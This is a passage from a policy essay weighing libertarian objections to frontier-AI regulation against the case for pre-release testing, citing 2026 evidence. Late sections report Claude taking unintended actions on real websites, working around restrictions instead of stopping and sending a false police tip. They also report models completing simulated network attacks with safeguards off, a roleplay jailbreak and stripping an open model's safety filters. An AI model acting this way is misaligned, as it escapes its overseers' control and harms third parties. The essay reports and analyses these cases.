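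Clark (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight*, reports that some AI leaders fear the framework's voluntary review will turn into mandatory approval. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that the criteria for covered models and the contacts with government may affect firms' competitive positions and their chances of government partnerships. Even if the law doesn't change, a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse review. A newcomer without security-cleared staff may also find a classified test harder to handle than an established contractor would.

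These predictions are reasonable, but they are not evidence that the order already works as a license. Good evidence would be a developer that declined the review and then lost contracts, or one that delayed a release because officials objected. Solowey had a similar fear about Biden's order, that agencies would turn soft wording into hard rules. He would presumably want a clear account of which new risk the review addresses and what harm delay would cause. The focus on cyber capabilities partly identifies the risk, but the classified benchmark makes it difficult for outsiders to check.

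The government apparently took a more forceful step the same month. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be a Mistake*, an opinion piece Xu co-wrote, mentions in passing an action that prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from accessing Anthropic's most advanced models. This is thin evidence for the details. If the account is right, the government must have used some power other than the voluntary framework, and a developer can face a binding limit on access even without a licensing system.

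Neither episode looks like large companies using safety rules to shut out small ones. The reported calls to Trump came from technology leaders who wanted less oversight, and the restriction fell on one of the strongest developers. Pushing for less oversight can also be a form of capture, because an industry may gain as much from weakening a rule as from writing one. Xu also mentions that the government could take shares in frontier AI companies. That would strengthen the older worry about rules that shut out small companies, since the government would then profit when the companies it oversees face fewer competitors.

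### What Cato's writers propose now

Cato's writers differ on legislation. Londono argues that if the Trump administration backs away from its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. He accepts that the government can take some action.

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for Cato in August, Frazier (2026) describes the risks of frontier models as very real and existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate them. He argues against a proposal, popular with AI companies and lawmakers, to create an AI equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. An AI version might test models before deployment and certify them as safe.

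Frazier's objection is partly about power. If the law required certification before release, a nominally private organization could decide whether a company could sell its main product. The Constitution limits how much of this authority Congress can give to private parties, so the government would have to supervise the organization closely. But close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. This happened in securities regulation, where Congress left much of the work to the exchanges in 1934, then greatly expanded the SEC's authority over them in 1975. A federal appeals court recently concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

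He would instead have Congress charter several private evaluators, each specializing in one kind of risk and supervised by an agency that already knows the field. Cybersecurity evaluators might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and biological ones to the Department of Health and Human Services. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models are covered and set a minimum standard for evaluations. Only a public agency could block a release, or at least an agency would have to promptly review an evaluator's decision to block one before it took effect.

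Frazier's plan is narrower than the agency Altman proposed, but it leaves room for something close to licensing. He accepts that the government may sometimes stop a deployment, a power that Trump's order disclaims. Like Solowey, he prefers narrow rules and existing agencies, but he does not reject premarket testing.

Frazier expects rival evaluators to develop better tests under the plan, but acknowledges the danger that developers will look for the most lenient evaluator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating. Small firms that build a model for a single application would benefit because they could skip irrelevant tests. A newcomer with a general-purpose model might have to satisfy several evaluators, with a fixed cost for each.

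## Does the argument hold if frontier models could cause a catastrophe?

Solowey has written only a few sentences about catastrophic AI risk, all in his iai News article. He calls it a "vital necessity" to solve the technical problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in people's interests. He also mentions ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity, and says the developer of such a system would rightly find it hard to escape liability. A developer who took reasonable care would have a defense. Solowey is not known to have applied his three tests to catastrophic risk, so any conclusion drawn from them about frontier models is an inference, not his stated view.

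Liability works less well for catastrophes than for bad investment advice. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Solowey notes in The Regulatory Review that negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer whose model had an ability nobody expected could argue that the resulting harm wasn't foreseeable.

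### Why some researchers want rules before release

Unexpected abilities are central to the case for regulating frontier models. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, worry about models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, exploit flaws in critical software or evade human control. They thought the next generation of models might have such abilities, and that the chance was high enough to justify rules for the few companies able to build such models.

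Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers had access to GPT-3 for nine months before they discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. People also find new abilities by training a finished model further or giving it tools, so a model could pass its tests and turn out to be dangerous later.

Misuse is hard to prevent after release. In April 2023, a user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. That trick exploited a weak safeguard, but even a good one can fail when the developer can't see the context that makes a request harmful.

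The abilities of frontier models also spread quickly. An open model comparable to GPT-3 appeared about two years after the original, and Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Using a model is much easier than building one, so people who could never have trained a dangerous model might still obtain and use one. Severe harm could then occur before courts or regulators had time to respond.

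For the riskiest models, Anderljung and Korinek suggest that developers might have to make a "safety case" to persuade a regulator that the risk is acceptable before release. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Solowey puts it on the regulator. Anderljung and Korinek argue that the stakes are high and that companies know far more about the technology than any agency does. This gap in knowledge is a serious problem for Solowey's approach, because a regulator can't validate a risk if most of the evidence is inside the company. A duty to report test results might partly satisfy both sides, since it would give the regulator evidence without blocking the release.

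Anderljung and Korinek accept that their rules could concentrate the market further, so they propose antitrust enforcement and subsidies for smaller developers. They also say that computing power, the usual basis for deciding which models to cover, is a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. They would loosen the rules if AI proved less dangerous than they expected.

### What libertarians and other critics reply

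Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some AI critics of "threat inflation" meant to frighten policymakers into extreme measures, though it accepts that many others argue levelheadedly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* calls existential risks important but says that end-of-the-world scenarios distract from more immediate problems such as data security. Both may be right about the public debate, but exaggeration by some people is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

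Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has a better argument for waiting. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Ball thinks early rules are hard to change later and could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. He would usually let a problem take shape before regulating it, but he makes exceptions. He opposed California's SB 1047 but supports its successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Against biological attacks, he favors several imperfect layers of defense that work together.

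Another reply is that existing law covers misuse. Neil Chilson and the Abundance Institute prefer punishing harmful uses to controlling development. Anderljung and Korinek agree that cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens are already crimes, but they question whether that is enough. They weren't sure the government could stop a company from deploying a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, even if officials learned of the plan beforehand. The president has emergency powers, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Energy have some relevant authority, but Congress designed none of these powers for this purpose.

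The government has since found at least one power it can use. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an export control directive to Anthropic on June 12, which is probably the restriction on foreign access that Xu mentioned. That weakens the claim that officials are helpless without a new statute. However, export controls govern foreigners' access to technology and would not obviously stop a dangerous release to Americans or an accident inside a company. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends filling obvious gaps in existing law without protecting established companies from competition. A rule of this kind could pass Solowey's tests if the regulator identified the gap.

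Critics also argue that delay leads to deaths and lost wealth, a version of the Law & Liberty essay's argument that slowing innovation is itself dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* argues that even a 90-day review could be a strategic loss, because rivals would keep improving their models in the meantime. McGarry's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026) blames a fearful obsession with safety for heavy-handed state laws. Some conservatives disagree. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) points out that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect things they value, including national security.

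### Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

Solowey weighs benefits and risks equally. Suppose a rule gives up benefits worth 20 to remove a 1% chance of a large loss. If the loss is 1,000, the rule fails this test because it prevents an expected loss of only 10. If the loss is 10,000, the rule prevents an expected loss of 100 and passes.

So equal weighing doesn't in itself favor deregulation. It tends to in Solowey's examples because most of the harms he discusses are limited and courts can often award the victims compensation.

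Whether the rule is justified also depends on how much of the danger it removes. If it removed only a tenth of the danger in the second case, it would prevent an expected loss of 10, which is not enough to justify it.

Estimating the probability is much harder. With a possible loss of 10,000, the rule breaks even at a probability of 0.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should therefore reject the rule, while someone who puts it at 5% should accept it, and we have no past AI catastrophes to check either estimate against. Averaging the two gives about 2.5%, or an expected loss of about 250, but almost all of that comes from the higher estimate.

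In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) imagines government scientists who warn of a substantial risk that a new technology will do enormous harm to civilians but can't quantify that risk. He argues that policymakers should not put off dealing with AI's risks just because those risks are uncertain. His argument is persuasive if the scientists can explain how the harm would happen, and much less so if they can only say that it's conceivable.

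Acting on speculative estimates is dangerous because they can justify almost any rule. A one in 100 million chance of losing 10 billion is an expected loss of 100, so a large enough imagined loss can outweigh any ordinary benefit. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their money by promising an absurdly large reward. Broughel, the economist who wrote *Rules for Robots*, tells policymakers to avoid it and to remember that regulation involves tradeoffs.

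Broughel's warning applies to speculative benefits too. A one in 100 million chance that AI will bring gains of 10 billion would count as heavily against a rule as an equally likely loss of that size would count for it. If the possible losses on both sides were infinite, the calculation would give no answer. A sensible regulator would ask for the same kind of evidence about benefits and harms, such as a plausible mechanism and test results.

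### Irreversible losses and the limits of testing

People can usually learn from a regulatory mistake. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, for example, the firm can repay its clients and fix the software. But if people permanently lost control of AI, they would have no chance to apply the lesson. Repeated small risks also add up. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 40% over 50 years.

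This can make a temporary delay worthwhile even when a ban is not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and would cause a loss of 1,000, and that banning it would forgo benefits worth 20. As before, the ban is not worthwhile, because it gives up 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But if a year of testing costs 2 and would reveal the danger, the regulator can ban the model only if the tests find something. The expected cost is then 2 plus 1% of 20, or 2.2, which is well below the expected loss of 10 that it avoids. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues more sweepingly that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep future options open.

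Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient who dies waiting for a better diagnosis, and a temporary review may become permanent. The calculation also assumes that testing works. If the tests caught the danger half the time, the delay would still be worthwhile, avoiding an expected loss of 5 while causing a loss of about 2.1. If they missed nearly everything, the delay would achieve almost nothing.

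Solowey's antibiotic analogy is least helpful here. Scientists could test halicin before anyone took it, and the molecule had no way to leave the laboratory and act on its own. An AI agent with internet access can do harm during the test. The researchers also knew they were looking for whether halicin killed bacteria. Nobody has a full list of the harmful things a general-purpose model might do, so a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it has none.

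Outcome-based rules might still be useful if regulators counted test results as outcomes. For example, an agency could require safeguards for any model that broke into a simulated network, without needing to know how the model worked. That would keep Solowey's focus on what a system does, but the agency would be acting before anyone had been hurt.

### The evidence from 2026

The clearest evidence of a dangerous ability comes from hacking tests. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security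 design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The median cost was $168, according to AISI. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do without safeguards, which is different from what a member of the public can get them to do.

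OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high risk.

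The AISI results support Anderljung and Korinek's premise that frontier models can acquire dangerous abilities, and they make it hard to call the cyber risk speculative. They also matter for Solowey's first test because hacking, though an old crime, would change considerably if someone with little skill could buy a sophisticated attack for a few hundred dollars. The results don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Real networks often have defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses.

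Anthropic's evidence is about actions no one asked its models to take. In October, the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, a case Fortune also covered. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

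These incidents weaken the antibiotic analogy, because some of the unintended actions happened during tests. They give much weaker support to the premise that a catastrophe is likely. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for developers to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet by default, according to *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026). Such a rule would do fairly well on Solowey's test of narrow targeting, because it addresses one ability and one route by which harm can spread. One drawback is that a model tested only in isolation might behave differently on the real internet.

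OpenAI has shown that a company can hold back a model without a licensing law. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described the previous model as a significant step forward in alignment, so progress on safety isn't automatic.

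OpenAI's decision to shelve the model supports the libertarian premise that developers have their own reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the risk of lawsuits. It also weakens the claim that only a license can stop a bad release. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, and nothing obliges a competitor to do the same. A safety mandate could help by requiring every frontier developer to test its models and publish the results, while leaving the decision to release with the company.

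The best recent evidence that delaying AI means losing benefits comes from medicine. In October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. This supports the premise that delaying AI can lead to preventable deaths, although the study measured diagnostic accuracy in simulations, not patient survival.

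A rule on frontier models would delay such benefits only to the extent that they depend on the newest models. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 40,000 lives a year. Delaying it by 90 days for a review would lead to about 10,000 deaths. To save at least as many lives, the review would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed 10 million people by at least 0.1 percentage points. If models already on the market could provide 90% of the benefit, the delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths, and a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough.
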